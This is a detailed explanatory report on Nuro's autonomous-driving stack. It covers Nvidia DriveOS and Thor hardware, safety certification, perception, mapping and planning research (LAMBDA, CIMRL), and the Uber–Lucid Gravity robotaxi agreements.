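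The system's slowest response time matters as much as its average. At 72 km/h, a car whose system usually responds in 80 milliseconds but occasionally takes 400 would sometimes travel 8 metres before starting to brake. Nvidia's operating system can give GPU tasks high, medium or low priority, which should help keep less important work from delaying driving tasks.

### Where Nvidia's software ends and Nuro's begins

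Tilo Schwarz of Nuro said in a May 2026 interview with Dickmann that Nvidia's part ends with the device drivers and "platform components below the OS". By this account, Nuro's software recognises a pedestrian and decides to brake, while Nvidia's software loads the camera image into memory and makes the GPU available.

Cole wrote in 2024 that the Nuro Driver's computer runs DriveOS, Nvidia's operating system for its in-vehicle computers. DriveOS includes CUDA, which lets programs use the GPU, and TensorRT, one of the compilers that FTL uses. Unless Nuro has since replaced them, its models still depend on Nvidia software above the driver level. Schwarz was probably describing who writes the driving software, and his account of that is consistent with Nuro's other statements.

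DriveOS also includes DriveWorks, a set of tools for perception and for combining sensor data. Nvidia also sells a complete driving system, DRIVE AV. Judging by Schwarz's description, the robotaxi probably uses neither.

Much of DriveOS's work is to keep faults from spreading unnoticed. Nvidia's (2025) feature list for DriveOS 7.0 describes memory that corrects single-bit errors and detects two-bit errors. The software can also report when a camera image has frozen or arrived late. A frozen image looks normal, so a driving system that relied on it would treat a crosswalk as empty after someone had stepped onto it.

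A production version of DriveOS also disables the debugging tools and remote login that engineers use during development, because an attacker could use them too. Nuro has not said which version the robotaxi runs.

### What the safety certificates cover

ISO 26262 is the main international standard for functional safety in cars. It defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctions (Burke, *Safe Travels*). The standard grades safety requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Requirements for steering and braking often fall under D because a failure at speed could kill someone.

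Nvidia's operating system has moved up this scale. Burke reported that the German inspection company TÜV SÜD had certified DRIVE OS 5.2 to ASIL B. In January 2025, Nvidia (2025) announced that DriveOS 6.0 conformed to ASIL D but that the certificate was pending. When it introduced the Thor kit later that year, Nvidia wrote that DriveOS 7 was "targeting" ASIL D.

In 2026 Nvidia introduced Halos Core as the next generation of DriveOS. Nvidia says it complies with ASIL D and includes a hypervisor, software that isolates safety-critical functions so that a failure elsewhere cannot reach the vehicle controls. According to Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* (2026), TÜV SÜD has inspected the Thor chip and certified Halos Core for ISO 26262. Neither source connects the certificate to Nuro's robotaxi, which may run an earlier release.

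Even the strictest certificate would cover only the risk from malfunctions, such as a memory error that corrupts a brake command. Nuro's model could still misclassify a motorcycle as a shadow when every component is working. Nvidia also states in its feature list that customers are solely responsible for making sure its products suit their use. Nuro therefore has to show in its own safety case that the complete system is safe, though using certified parts reduces the work.

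### Backup computing and the number of Thor chips

If a driverless car's computer fails at 45 mph, something still has to steer and brake until the car reaches a minimal risk condition.

Some protection against hardware faults is on the chip or beside it. Nvidia's datasheet for IGX Thor, a related industrial product, lists a "functional safety island", a separate area of the chip for safety functions. The DRIVE kit also has a safety microcontroller from the Japanese company Renesas. DriveOS reports hardware errors, abnormal voltages and overheating to it, so there is a record of the fault outside the failed chip. But this kind of microcontroller is not nearly powerful enough to run Nuro's neural networks.

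Nuro could also run two driving programs side by side. In its 2024 licensing announcement, Nuro mentioned "redundant systems and a parallel autonomy stack", and Nvidia says Thor can run a full driving system and a separate safety system at the same time. This would help if one program caught the other's mistake. But if both ran on one chip, a power failure in that chip would stop both.

A second Thor guards against that. DriveOS 7.0 can send the same camera images to more than one chip, and if the link between two Thors drops, it can restore the link without restarting either chip. Nvidia's *Physical AI Takes the Wheel*, from September 2026, says the company's DRIVE Hyperion 10 reference design has two Thors so that a vehicle can keep driving after one fails. Nvidia's *High-Performance In-Vehicle Computing for Autonomous Vehicles* describes both as being on a single board. On a shared board,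 they would need separate power and cooling, or one fault could still disable both.

The number of Thors in the Gravity robotaxi does not appear to be public. Lucid's January 2026 release describes a computer "based on" Thor but gives no number. Nvidia's September overview also gives no number for this car, though it lists eight for a vehicle from another company, Tensor. Thor is part of Hyperion, but the robotaxi does not necessarily use the whole Hyperion design. IMPO's *Lucid Intends to Deliver First Level 4 Autonomous EVs for Consumers* mentions two Thors in a Lucid, but it refers to the company's planned midsize cars for private buyers.

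Nuro claims that the Gravity can keep driving safely after any single fault. If that includes a computer fault, the car needs a second computer that can control it when the Thor fails. This backup could be another Thor running the full system, or a smaller computer that can only bring the car to a safe stop. The smaller computer would be cheaper, but the car probably could not finish its trip with it. Either backup would depend on Lucid's duplicate steering and braking, because a working computer cannot stop a car whose only brake system has failed.

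### Moving to another chip

Schwarz told Dickmann that Nuro relies "heavily" on Nvidia's platform for the Uber robotaxi but tries not to tie itself too closely to any single chip in the long term. He said that running on more than one chip would reduce risk and attract more customers. A carmaker that has already chosen another company's computer may not want to add a Thor just for Nuro. A shortage of Thor computers or a fault in their design would also affect every vehicle that uses them.

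FTL should make it easier for Nuro to move to another chip. It takes models in a common format and can send each segment to a different compiler, so Nuro could add a compiler for the new chip without rebuilding its models from scratch. The parts tuned for Nvidia would take more work. Nuro would have to convert or replace its CUDA code, and a model prepared for NVFP4 may need a different number format, then new accuracy tests.

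Nuro would also have to remeasure every delay and repeat the fault tests, since another chip fails in different ways. Staying with Nvidia is easier because, according to Nvidia, developers can move software from older DRIVE computers to newer ones. Schwarz did not name a second chip, so portability is a design goal that Nuro has yet to demonstrate in a Level 4 car.

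## 2024: Nuro's models for perception, mapping and planning

While Nuro was moving to Nvidia's new computer, its engineers were rebuilding the software that would run on it. During 2024 they published posts and papers on how the Nuro Driver recognises road users, maps the road and chooses a path. Nuro was then testing with Priuses and delivery robots, a year before its robotaxi deal with Uber and Lucid. The robotaxi's software developed from this work, though Nuro has changed it since.

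### One perception model instead of many

Nuro's perception system began as a collection of small neural networks, each of which did one task with one sensor or group of sensors. One network might find cars in lidar data while another read traffic lights from camera images. In *Unified Perception Model* (October 2024), Wang, Chakraborty and colleagues presented a single model to replace these networks. It takes in data from all the sensors and is used for many tasks.

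Nuro gave two reasons for the change. First, small models that use the same camera must each extract features from its images (numbers that represent patterns such as edges and shapes), while a shared model does this only once. Second, sharing helps with tasks that have few labelled examples. A network trained on millions of ordinary pedestrians has already learned much of what it needs to recognise a police officer directing traffic, even if engineers have labelled only a few thousand officers.

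*Nuro Perception Stack* (2026), an unsigned digest of Nuro's technical posts, describes the model in four stages:

1. A separate encoder for each type of sensor turns the raw data into features.
2. A fusion module places all the features in one three-dimensional grid of small boxes, called voxels. A camera pixel has a colour and a direction but no distance, so the module has to work out which voxels it belongs to. Lidar points come with a position, and radar adds speed.
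3. A temporal module lines up the grid with grids from previous moments, so the model can estimate how things are moving.
4. Several small output networks, or "heads", use the result. One detects and tracks objects, and others locate the car, map the road, classify objects or work out which parts of the space are occupied.

The occupancy head is useful for objects that fit none of the model's categories. If a sofa has fallen off a truck into the car's lane, the system must detect a solid obstacle there, even if the model has no class for sofas.

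Combining the sensors' data before detecting objects helps when each sensor picks up only a faint signal. In the left-turn example, suppose one van in ten hides a motorcycle, and the camera, radar and lidar each detect a weak sign that would by itself raise the probability of a motorcycle to 40%. If three separate models each reported an object only at 50% or above, all three would miss it. But each sign multiplies the odds by six, so if the sensors' errors are independent, the three together raise the odds from 1 to 9 to 24 to 1, a probability of 96%. The actual gain would be smaller because real sensors' errors are not fully independent. Heavy rain, for example, weakens cameras and lidar at the same time.

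A model that relies on all its sensors could fail badly when one stops working. According to the digest, Nuro guards against this with "sensor dropout", which hides the data from randomly chosen sensors during training. The model then has to learn to find a pedestrian without data from the front camera, for example.

The digest also lists gains from Nuro's release notes. In September 2023, merging the localisation and perception models cut their delay by 72%. In April 2024, a new image encoder improved the detection of emergency vehicles by 5% without more false alarms. The unified design also raised recall (the share the model finds) for people directing traffic by 10%. The digest gives no starting values, so these percentages are hard to judge. A 10% gain in recall could mean a rise from 50% to 55%, which removes a tenth of the misses, or from 90% to 99%, which removes nine-tenths.

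Boubezari and colleagues noted that using one model for several tasks takes less computing power and memory than using separate models, but that a single GPU limits the model's size unless engineers split it up. Engineers also have to retest every task when they change the shared part, since a change that helps with traffic lights could make pedestrian detection worse.

In August 2026, Waymo (2026) described a similar move to fewer, larger models. Like Schwarz at Nuro, the company argued against combining them into a single black box that turns camera pixels into steering commands.

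### Old maps and live sensors

One of the shared model's tasks is online mapping, which means working out the road layout from sensor data as the car drives. The older approach is to store a high-definition (HD) map, which records curbs, lane lines, stop signs and signals to within a few centimetres. *Exploring HD Mapping that Scales* (Bateman, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that many companies adopted HD maps because nobody expected early perception systems to detect all these features reliably. Most features outside construction zones stayed the same for months or years, which was less change than engineers had feared, so cars could report a mismatch and people could correct the map later.

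Cost turned out to be the bigger problem. People have to label every street before a service can start, and then keep the labels up to date. In an area with little traffic, the business may never earn back the cost of labeling. That expense matters even more for a company that wants to license its system in many cities.

Mapping everything online would avoid the cost, but a car's sensors have a limited range and cannot see through a parked van. In Nuro's experiments, the model mapped a 90-metre square centred on the car, so it reached only 45 metres ahead. At 45 mph the car covers that distance in 2.2 seconds, and the emergency stop in the earlier example would take 36 metres of it. That leaves little time to discover that the lane ahead has become a turning lane, whereas a stored map shows the lanes at any distance.

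Nuro therefore tested a hybrid in which the model receives both the sensor data and an old map. The software converts the lines of the old map into tokens, the units that a transformer processes. The tokens serve as a first guess at the road layout, which the model refines in several rounds by comparing it with the sensor data. When the team instead supplied the map as an additional input, the model failed a basic test of whether it could learn from a few examples.

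Real road changes are too rare to provide much training data. Researchers elsewhere had suggested deliberately adding errors to accurate maps and training a model to correct them. Nuro could check whether this worked because it had years of old maps. For *Exploring Real World Map Change Generalization of Prior Informed HD Map* (2024), Nuro trained models on more than 13,700 scenes from Houston and Mountain View. It then gave them its 2020 map and tested them on 1,240 scenes from the second half of 2023, all from places where the road had changed since the map was made.

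The scores below are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model draws the right lines close to their true positions. The simulated test used artificially damaged maps, and the real test used the outdated 2020 map.

| Damage to the maps in training | Simulated test | Real test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.898 | 0.824 |
| Small amounts of six kinds | 0.993 | 0.857 |
| The same, but with larger errors in the car's position | 0.994 | 0.865 |
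| The same six kinds, but with 80% of lines deleted | 0.601 | 0.607 |

The model in the first row was trained only on undamaged maps, so it learned to copy the map instead of using the sensor data. It still scored 0.824 on real changes, because most lines in a changed scene have not moved. A model can therefore score high and still get the few changed lines wrong.

Training on slightly damaged maps removed 94% of the remaining error in the simulated test, but only 19% in the real one. The models handled a moved curb or a new driveway, but mostly reproduced the old map when a road had gained a median or an intersection had been rebuilt. A car relying on such a map could plan a left turn through a new median, although other parts of the system should still detect the median as an obstacle.

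Bateman and colleagues suspected that the old map is right so often that the model learns to rely on it over the sensors. In a hypothetical case where a line on the map is right 99% of the time and a sensor reading 95% of the time, with independent errors, the map is right in about 84% of the cases where only one of them is. Relying on the map therefore works well on average, but not beside a construction site, where the map is much more likely to be wrong. The model needs to recognise such places, and training on randomly damaged maps apparently does not teach it to.

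Nuro later reported progress in relying less on stored maps. In February 2025, it announced in *National Data Collection Initiative* (2025) that its system could create precise maps of San Francisco without "context maps", but it gave no accuracy figure. *ArgoTweak* (2025), a research paper on updating stored maps, still found that maps made online often lack the accuracy and detail of hand-labeled ones.

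In April 2026, Nuro's co-founder asked in *The Map Debate* (Zhu, 2026) whether self-driving cars need HD maps at all. The answer depends on what the map is for. A car that can see the road well enough to detect errors in its map doesn't need a perfect one, but even an imperfect map can help when a truck blocks the car's view. Nuro's 2024 results support using an old map as a hint, but not relying on it without a separate check for major changes.

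Nuro now advertises online mapping built on its own "geographic foundation model", which identifies signs, crosswalks, lane restrictions and right-of-way. This suggests that Nuro still prefers live mapping, but the description does not specify how detailed the Gravity's stored map is.

### LAMBDA described the driving but did not control it

A map and a list of objects are not always enough to understand a scene. If a car ahead has stopped at a green light, it may have broken down, or it may be waiting for a line of traffic to clear. People work this out from general knowledge, and large language models have learned a lot of it from text. *LAMBDA* (Arbabi, Yao and colleagues, May 2024) presented a language model that ran on the test car's computer and answered questions about its driving.

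Understanding AI's *How transformer-based networks are improving self-driving software* describes a reporter's demonstration ride in a Prius. The main question a passenger asked, using a tablet connected to the car, was "What are you doing, and why?" The first answer on the tablet was that the car had stopped to yield to a pedestrian who might cross its path. A few seconds later, the answer was that the car was accelerating because its path was clear.

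LAMBDA joined a pre-trained language model to a behaviour model already trained on hundreds of millions of driving examples. The driving system supplied the "world state", which included the car's route and motion, nearby road users, and information from the map and perception models. The behaviour model turned this into tokens that the language model could process alongside the words of a question. Engineers trained the combined model further on labelled examples.

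LAMBDA could also refer to road users by their ID numbers from the perception system. In one scene, its explanation was that the car was yielding to cyclists 813 and 925. An engineer can use those numbers to check whether the answer is about the right cyclists.

Arbabi and colleagues called the 2024 version a commentary system and described decision-making as a future goal. They listed several obstacles:

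- The model has to pick up everything in the scene that matters for a decision.
- Language is either too vague or too slow for some decisions. "Let the cyclist go first" does not specify how hard to brake, and a description precise enough to do so would take longer to generate.
- Language models sometimes make things up, so another part of the system has to be able to block an unsafe decision.
- A passenger's words could influence the model, so the system has to control tightly what reaches it.

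LAMBDA's explanations could also sound right without giving the real reason for the car's behavior, because it learned to produce ones that fit the information it received about the car's motion and surroundings. If the car stopped because the planner had misread a shadow, and a pedestrian was standing nearby, LAMBDA might have given the pedestrian as the reason. Nuro did not report how often the explanations matched the planner's calculations. The explanations could reassure a passenger, but engineers investigating a crash would need the planner's records.

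Andrew Chapin of Nuro told Understanding AI that techniques borrowed from language models had made the company's vehicles smoother and more confident. A transformer can predict the paths of cars in much the same way that it predicts words, without using any language. Nuro could therefore use transformers for driving separately from LAMBDA, which only produced language.

Other companies have since connected language more closely to driving. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) combines written reasoning about cause and effect with path planning. Nvidia also offers developers of self-driving cars a newer model, Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 34 billion parameters, 32 billion of them in the reasoning model.

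Speed is an obstacle for a model of that size. Its 32 billion weights take up 16 GB at 4 bits each, and Thor would need at least 59 milliseconds to read them from memory. If the model reads all its weights once for each word, a 20-word explanation would take about 1.2 seconds, and a car at 45 mph would travel 24 metres in that time. A developer could use a smaller model, have the model write less, or have it advise a faster planner. Nuro has not published LAMBDA's size.

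### CIMRL: choosing among candidate paths

Unlike LAMBDA, *CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024) chose the car's path. Its name is short for "Combining Imitation and Reinforcement Learning", the two methods it used to teach a car to drive.

In imitation learning, a model copies recorded human driving. This gives it a natural style, but the recordings contain few near-crashes because people rarely have them. Small errors can also build up. If the car drifts slightly to the left of where a human would be, the recordings cover its position less well, so its next action is likely to be worse.

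In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error in a simulator, where it can crash without hurting anyone. But engineers have to express good driving as a numerical reward, and the model may earn that reward in ways they didn't intend. For example, a reward for progress alone would favour cutting off other drivers.

In CIMRL, a "motion generator" proposes several possible paths, each a series of positions and headings over the next few seconds. The generator can be a model trained on human driving, a conventional planner, or both. Reinforcement learning then trains a separate model to choose among the paths. Choosing is much easier to learn than steering from scratch, and most of the paths already look like normal driving. CIMRL keeps imitation and reinforcement learning separate, whereas an earlier method, BC-SAC, trained one model with both at the same time.

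**The objective.** A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing a path in each situation. CIMRL looks for the policy that makes the most progress while keeping risk below a limit:

maximise J_task(π), subject to J_risk(π) < ε

J_task is the expected total of future rewards, such as progress along the route. J_risk is the expected total of future costs, such as collisions, and ε is the limit on J_risk. Both totals discount later events. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, for example, a reward ten steps ahead counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its full value.

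The risk limit is separate from the reward so that no amount of progress can make a path acceptable if its risk is too high. If engineers simply subtracted risk from progress, a large enough gain in progress could make up for a dangerous manoeuvre.

One neural network estimates each candidate path's task value, Q_task, and another estimates its risk, Q_risk. The task policy chooses from the paths within the risk limit. If there are none, a "recovery policy" takes over and picks the path with the lowest risk until the car is back in a safe situation.

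A hard limit could make the car change its behaviour abruptly when a path's risk rises just above ε. To smooth this out, CIMRL divides the task value by a number that grows with the risk, so a path becomes less attractive as its risk nears the limit. This works only when task values are positive, because dividing a negative value by a larger number brings it closer to zero, which would make a riskier path score higher.

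In this example, which uses invented numbers, a car is waiting to turn left, the risk limit is 0.10, and the generator proposes three paths. The adjustment divides the task value by e^(0.3k), where k is the number of whole steps of 0.03 in the estimated risk.

| Candidate path | Task value | Estimated risk | Within the limit? | Adjusted task value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn now | 10 | 0.30 | No | – |
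| Edge forward, then turn | 8 | 0.08 | Yes | 8 ÷ 1.82 = 4.4 |
| Wait for the next gap | 5 | 0.01 | Yes | 5 ÷ 1 = 5.0 |

Turning now would make the most progress, but it exceeds the limit. Edging forward is allowed and has a higher task value than waiting, but after the adjustment waiting has the higher value, so the car waits.

If the view past the van then improves and the risk of edging forward falls to 0.05, that path's adjusted value rises to 8 ÷ 1.35 = 5.9, and the car edges forward. If instead a motorcycle swerves towards the car and the three risks rise to 0.60, 0.35 and 0.15, every path is over the limit, so the recovery policy picks the least risky one, which is waiting.

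The recovery policy can only choose from the paths on the list, so the car cannot reverse if the generator has not proposed it, even when reversing is the safest move. The risk scores are also estimates from a neural network, so the safety "guarantees" that Booher and colleagues describe are only as reliable as those estimates. For example, a dangerous path would fall within the limit if the network scored its risk at 0.05.

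Collisions are rare even in simulation, and the mistake that causes one may come several seconds earlier. Simple training methods pass information about a crash back one step at a time, which is slow. CIMRL uses Tree Backup, which passes that information back through a whole sequence of choices.

Nuro's engineers also used facts about driving to keep early training stable. At 45 mph, a car covers about 10 metres in half a second. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a choice every half second, the total for future progress cannot exceed 10 ÷ (1 − 0.95), or 200 metres. Engineers can use a limit like this to start the network with sensible estimates instead of random ones.

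The team tested CIMRL in Waymax, a public simulator built on Waymo's open collection of driving scenes. The candidate paths came from MTR, a motion prediction model. One baseline followed MTR's most probable path, and another sampled one of its paths according to their probabilities. The third, SAC, was a reinforcement learning method that did not choose from a list of paths.

| Method | Average distance from the human driver's path | Collisions | Driving off the road |
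|---|---|---|---|
| MTR, most probable path | 29.93 m | 41.29% | 14.22% |
| MTR, random choice | 30.78 m | 43.28% | 15.39% |
| SAC | 0.58 m | 18.03% | 24.73% |
| CIMRL | 1.62 m | 16.76% | 21.65% |

CIMRL had 59% fewer collisions than following MTR's most probable path, but it drove off the road about 50% more often. The paper calls its off-road result "competitive", which is hard to reconcile with that increase. Booher and colleagues attribute the off-road driving to MTR, because small errors in the car's heading build up and rotate the goals MTR proposes until they lie off the road. This explanation is plausible, and it again shows how much CIMRL depends on its list of paths.

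CIMRL's results are closer to SAC's. CIMRL had 7% fewer collisions and left the road less often, but SAC stayed closer to the human driver's path. The paper reports no repeated runs or margins of error, so the difference in collisions could be partly due to chance. The table is therefore much stronger evidence for adding reinforcement learning to imitation than for CIMRL's particular design.

A collision rate of 17% would be far too high on a real road. The test allowed a choice only every half second and used a motion generator that worked poorly once the car left the recorded path. Its results can be used to compare methods under the same conditions, but not to predict how often a Nuro vehicle would crash.

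Nuro also trained CIMRL on hundreds of thousands of its own real and synthetic scenes and tested it in simulation on 30,000 difficult ones. The baseline, which learns only by imitation, scores 100 for both collisions and getting stuck. The scores are probably relative to the baseline rather than percentages of scenes, since it is very unlikely that the baseline crashed and got stuck in every scene.

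If so, CIMRL had 18% fewer collisions and got stuck 45% less often when it chose from the imitation model's paths alone. When the engineers added backup paths from hand-written rules, it got stuck 83% less often than the baseline, but the reduction in collisions shrank to 12%. The extra paths helped the car keep moving but also gave it more unsafe options. This is a trade-off for a robotaxi, because a car that stops in traffic is also a hazard.

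The other road users in these scenes followed their recorded movements and did not react to the simulated car. If the simulated car braked earlier than the original driver, the car behind might hit it, although a real driver would probably have slowed down. Even a perfect policy would therefore have some collisions, and the test may penalise cautious driving.

Booher and colleagues wrote that the simulation results made them confident enough to run CIMRL policies on public roads. The paper is evidence that Nuro used the method in real vehicles in 2024, but it does not report how far the vehicles drove or any measure of how safely they drove, such as takeovers or crashes.

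### Larger models and more simulation

Language models improve fairly predictably as they grow, a pattern known as a scaling law. *ML Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, Ganesh and colleagues, March 2024) examined whether Nuro's driving models would improve in the same way with more data and computing power.

Nuro fitted a curve, L(N, D), that relates the behaviour model's loss L, a measure of its errors in training, to its number of parameters N and the amount of data D. Such a curve can save a lot of money, because a team can train several small models and use them to estimate whether a large one would be worth the cost. Nuro also compared perception models of different sizes to find the best one for each computing budget.

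Further gains usually take more compute as a model improves. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.1, an exponent chosen only for illustration. Doubling the compute would then remove 7% of that loss, and using ten times as much would remove 21%.

Waymo researchers later published a much larger study, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, which used 500,000 hours of driving and found that performance improved as a power law of computing power. Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025) presented this as confirmation that driving models scale like language models.

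The researchers also found that larger models did better in closed-loop tests, in which the model's choices affect what happens next. In an open-loop test, the model only has to predict what a recorded driver did. Their finding is compatible with the CIMRL paper, where MTR predicted well in open-loop tests but drove badly once it was in control. Making a model larger can improve its driving even if its prediction score is a poor guide to how well it drives.

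Unlike a model in a data centre, a model in a car also has to respond in time on the onboard computer. To meet this limit, Waymo trains a large "teacher" model and uses it to train a smaller "student" that runs in the car. Nuro's compiler, FTL, addresses the same problem by making a given model run faster.

In the Zoox paper *Scaling Is All You Need*, Harmel, Paras and colleagues (2023) explained that reinforcement learning by trial and error on real vehicles would be too dangerous and too slow. The alternative is to train in a fast, realistic simulator built on large amounts of real driving data, but spreading that work over many GPUs is difficult.

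As a rough estimate, if Nuro trained on 300,000 scenes of 30 seconds each, with two choices a second, a single pass would involve 18 million choices, and the generator would have to propose a new list of paths for each one. Training takes many passes because the policy has to try the scenes again as it changes. Nuro built infrastructure for this before it published CIMRL. *Enabling Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Booher, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced that work in January 2024.

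### Which of these components are in the robotaxi

Nuro's public descriptions of its current system include functions that match some of the 2024 work, most closely in perception, though they do not name LAMBDA or CIMRL. Nuro advertises perception that combines camera, radar and lidar data at an early stage, and the Gravity has all three types of sensor. Schwarz also said that the system still outputs objects, classes and tracks. The robotaxi therefore very probably uses a model developed from the unified perception model. The unsigned digest states that the same model serves both the delivery robots and the Gravity, but Nuro's product description does not confirm that.

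Nuro's current product also includes live mapping, but by 2026 the company had built this feature on a newer model. The 2024 hybrid is best seen as a step towards that version.

The link to LAMBDA is weaker. Nuro now describes a "language-aligned behavior world model" that produces driving decisions together with reasoning in words. This would give language a larger role than it had in 2024, but it is unclear from the description whether the reasoning guides the decision or only accompanies it. The same feature list includes driver-initiated lane changes, which make sense only in a privately owned car, so some of the list does not apply to the robotaxi. Messages on the Gravity's passenger screen, such as "Waiting for pedestrians", are not proof of a language model either, because a planner can trigger a fixed message without one.

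The only evidence of CIMRL's use in vehicles is the 2024 statement that its policies ran on public roads. The "verifiable safety logic" in the robotaxi, mentioned in Lucid's January 2026 release, is probably not CIMRL's risk limit, because a neural network produces CIMRL's risk score and engineers cannot verify it the way they can check a written rule. Nuro may still use a similar method to train its newer driving model, which it presented in April 2026 as the "Universal Autonomy Model".

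## 2025 to early 2026: The Uber and Lucid deal and its vehicle

On 17 July 2025, Uber, Lucid and Nuro announced a robotaxi programme exclusively for Uber's app, which gave Nuro a production car and a large customer for this software. In the joint release, Lucid wrote that Uber "aims to deploy 20,000 or more Lucid vehicles" with the Nuro Driver over six years, in dozens of markets. The partners planned to launch in a first US city in 2026 but have since postponed the launch to early 2027.

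Uber once tried to build its own self-driving system. It paused road tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and in December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another company developing the technology. For the new robotaxi, Uber paid other companies to do the work. According to GuruFocus' *Lucid Soars 40% After Uber Unveils Global Robotaxi Plan with Nuro*, Uber would invest $300 million in Lucid and, separately, a "multi-hundred-million-dollar" sum in Nuro.

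Uber's investments in Lucid and Nuro each later grew to about $500 million. The Lucid investment bought shares, while the Nuro investment, which Carscoops' *Uber Paused Self-Driving After A Fatal Crash* (2026) put at $500 million in June 2026, includes payments that depend on milestones.

### What Uber has to buy

Lucid and Uber had signed a vehicle production agreement the day before the announcement, whose stated aim of deploying 20,000 cars was not itself a commitment. On 14 April 2026 they signed a second agreement, and Lucid (2026) announced that Uber would invest another $200 million and that the programme had grown to at least 35,000 vehicles.

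According to Lucid's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Uber and the fleet operators it chooses agreed to buy at least 25,000 robotaxis based on Lucid's planned mid-size car. That brought Uber's total commitment to 35,000 vehicles, so the other 10,000 are Gravitys.

| | July 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's total investment in Lucid | $300 million | $500 million |
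| Total vehicles | 20,000 or more | At least 35,000 |
| Gravity | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Mid-size | None | 25,000 |
| Period | Six years | For the mid-size cars, six years from the start of production |

Electrek (2026) described the original commitment as 20,000 Gravitys. If that is right, the later deal raised the total by 75%, to 35,000 cars, but halved the Gravity order to 10,000, even though the Gravity was the only one of the two models Lucid was already building. Lucid's filing refers to "offset provisions" in the first contract, which apparently let 10,000 of the mid-size cars count against the Gravity order. News reports often omit the mid-size cars. Electrek's *Nuro secures California driverless permit for Lucid Gravity Uber robotaxis*, for example, describes all 35,000 as Gravitys.

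Uber's promise to buy at least 25,000 mid-size cars also depends on Lucid meeting several conditions. Lucid has to keep making the ordinary version of the car, meet volume and quality requirements, and fill orders on time, though it has never built a car in large numbers. For sales outside the United States, it must also obtain and keep the necessary permits.

Lucid filed the contract with parts blacked out. Its summary omits the price per car and what Uber would owe if it bought too few. It also doesn't name Nuro, referring only to "certain autonomous driving hardware". Nuro's role in the mid-size cars presumably depends on its own licence with Uber, whose terms are not public.

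Lucid aimed to start producing the mid-size robotaxi in late 2028, so Uber could still be taking delivery of the 25,000 vehicles in late 2034.

### What Uber paid for its stake

The April filing shows that an Uber subsidiary agreed to buy 24,038,462 Lucid shares for $200 million, or $8.32 each. Electrek reported from a later filing that Uber then held 37,753,583 shares, about 11.5% of the company. If Uber bought all of the other 13.7 million with its first $300 million, paid in September 2025, it paid about $21.87 each, and the price was 62% lower seven months later.

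Uber probably kept investing in Lucid because of the cars. Lucid intends to spend Uber's $200 million on designing and developing the mid-size robotaxi, so Uber is in effect paying for part of the engineering of a vehicle it has agreed to buy. With some exceptions, Uber cannot transfer the new shares for 18 months without Lucid's consent. On the same day, an affiliate of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, Lucid's majority shareholder, agreed to invest $550 million.

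### The vehicle shown at CES

The partners unveiled the robotaxi on 5 January 2026 at CES, the annual technology show in Las Vegas. They called it "production intent", meaning the design is close to what the factory will build. It seats up to six passengers and has room for luggage.

The halo on the roof holds sensors and an LED display that shows the rider's initials and the trip's status. Riders need a way to find their car among identical ones because there is no driver to call or wave to. James (2026), in *Lucid, Nuro and Uber present global robotaxi update during CES*, also listed heated seats among the features riders can control from the cabin screens.

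When a passenger presses the pull-over button on one of the screens, the car has to treat the request as a new destination and find a legal, safe place to stop. It can't just brake, because it may be in a left-turn lane or beside a row of parked cars.

The Gravity is an expensive choice for a taxi. In *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch*, Kothari gave a starting price of $81,750 for the passenger version, without self-driving equipment. At that price, 10,000 cars would cost about $818 million. Lucid has not disclosed the price of the robotaxi.

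In return, Uber gets a car that can spend more of the day carrying passengers. Kothari reported a range of up to 450 miles and charging that adds 200 miles in 11 minutes. A taxi that drove 250 miles a day could finish its shift without charging. The robotaxi will do somewhat worse than the passenger car because its sensors add weight and drag and its computer uses power, but Lucid has not said by how much.

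### Backup steering, braking and power

At an investor conference, Lucid's chief financial officer, Taoufiq Boussaid, gave another reason for Uber's choice. He called the Gravity "a fit-for-purpose car with a redundant architecture", InsideEVs reported. A redundant architecture has backups for important systems.

In an ordinary car, the driver is a large part of the backup. If the power steering fails, the driver can still turn the wheel with some effort, and if the brakes lose assistance, the driver can press the pedal harder. A driverless car needs a second set of electronics and motors for this.

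Those backups also need their own electricity and data connections. NVIDIA's *A Force to Be Reckoned With*, an older post about Lucid's cars, describes a "dual-rail" power system and an Ethernet ring that support braking and steering. If one power rail short-circuits, the other still works. In the ring, each control unit connects to two neighbours, so if a cable breaks, messages can travel the other way. A second break could cut off part of the ring.

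The post covers both the Lucid Air sedan and the Gravity, so it does not prove that the robotaxi uses the same layout. When Lucid closed Uber's first investment in September 2025, it wrote more generally that the robotaxi would use the Gravity's "redundant electrical and controls architectures".

A rough calculation shows why backups matter in a large fleet. If 10,000 robotaxis each drove ten hours a day, they would drive 36.5 million hours a year. With a steering system that fails once in a million hours, the fleet would have about 36 steering failures a year. If each car had a second, fully independent system with the same failure rate and stopped within an hour of the first fault, both systems in a car would fail in the same hour about once in 27,000 years across the fleet.

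Real backups are never fully independent. If one failure in a hundred disabled both systems, perhaps through a shared software bug or water in a shared connector, one car in the fleet would lose all steering about once every three years. Engineers therefore have to look for anything the two systems share, as well as count the duplicate parts. Lucid has not published that analysis.

Awan (2026) reported that Lucid built redundant steering and braking into the Gravity from the earliest stages and described the platform as "built for autonomy first, humans second". The claim about redundancy is plausible, but the quoted description is marketing, since Lucid sold the Gravity to human drivers before it had a robotaxi programme.

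### How the equipment goes on

Boussaid also said the Gravity "required minimal changes" to work as a robotaxi, unlike vehicles that need many added sensors "like lidar". The comparison is odd because the robotaxi also gets added lidar, cameras and radar. His remark makes more sense for the steering, brakes and power supply, which are much harder to add to a finished car than a roof module.

Once Lucid has fitted Nuro's equipment at its Arizona factory, Uber will buy the equipped cars, according to EVMagz.

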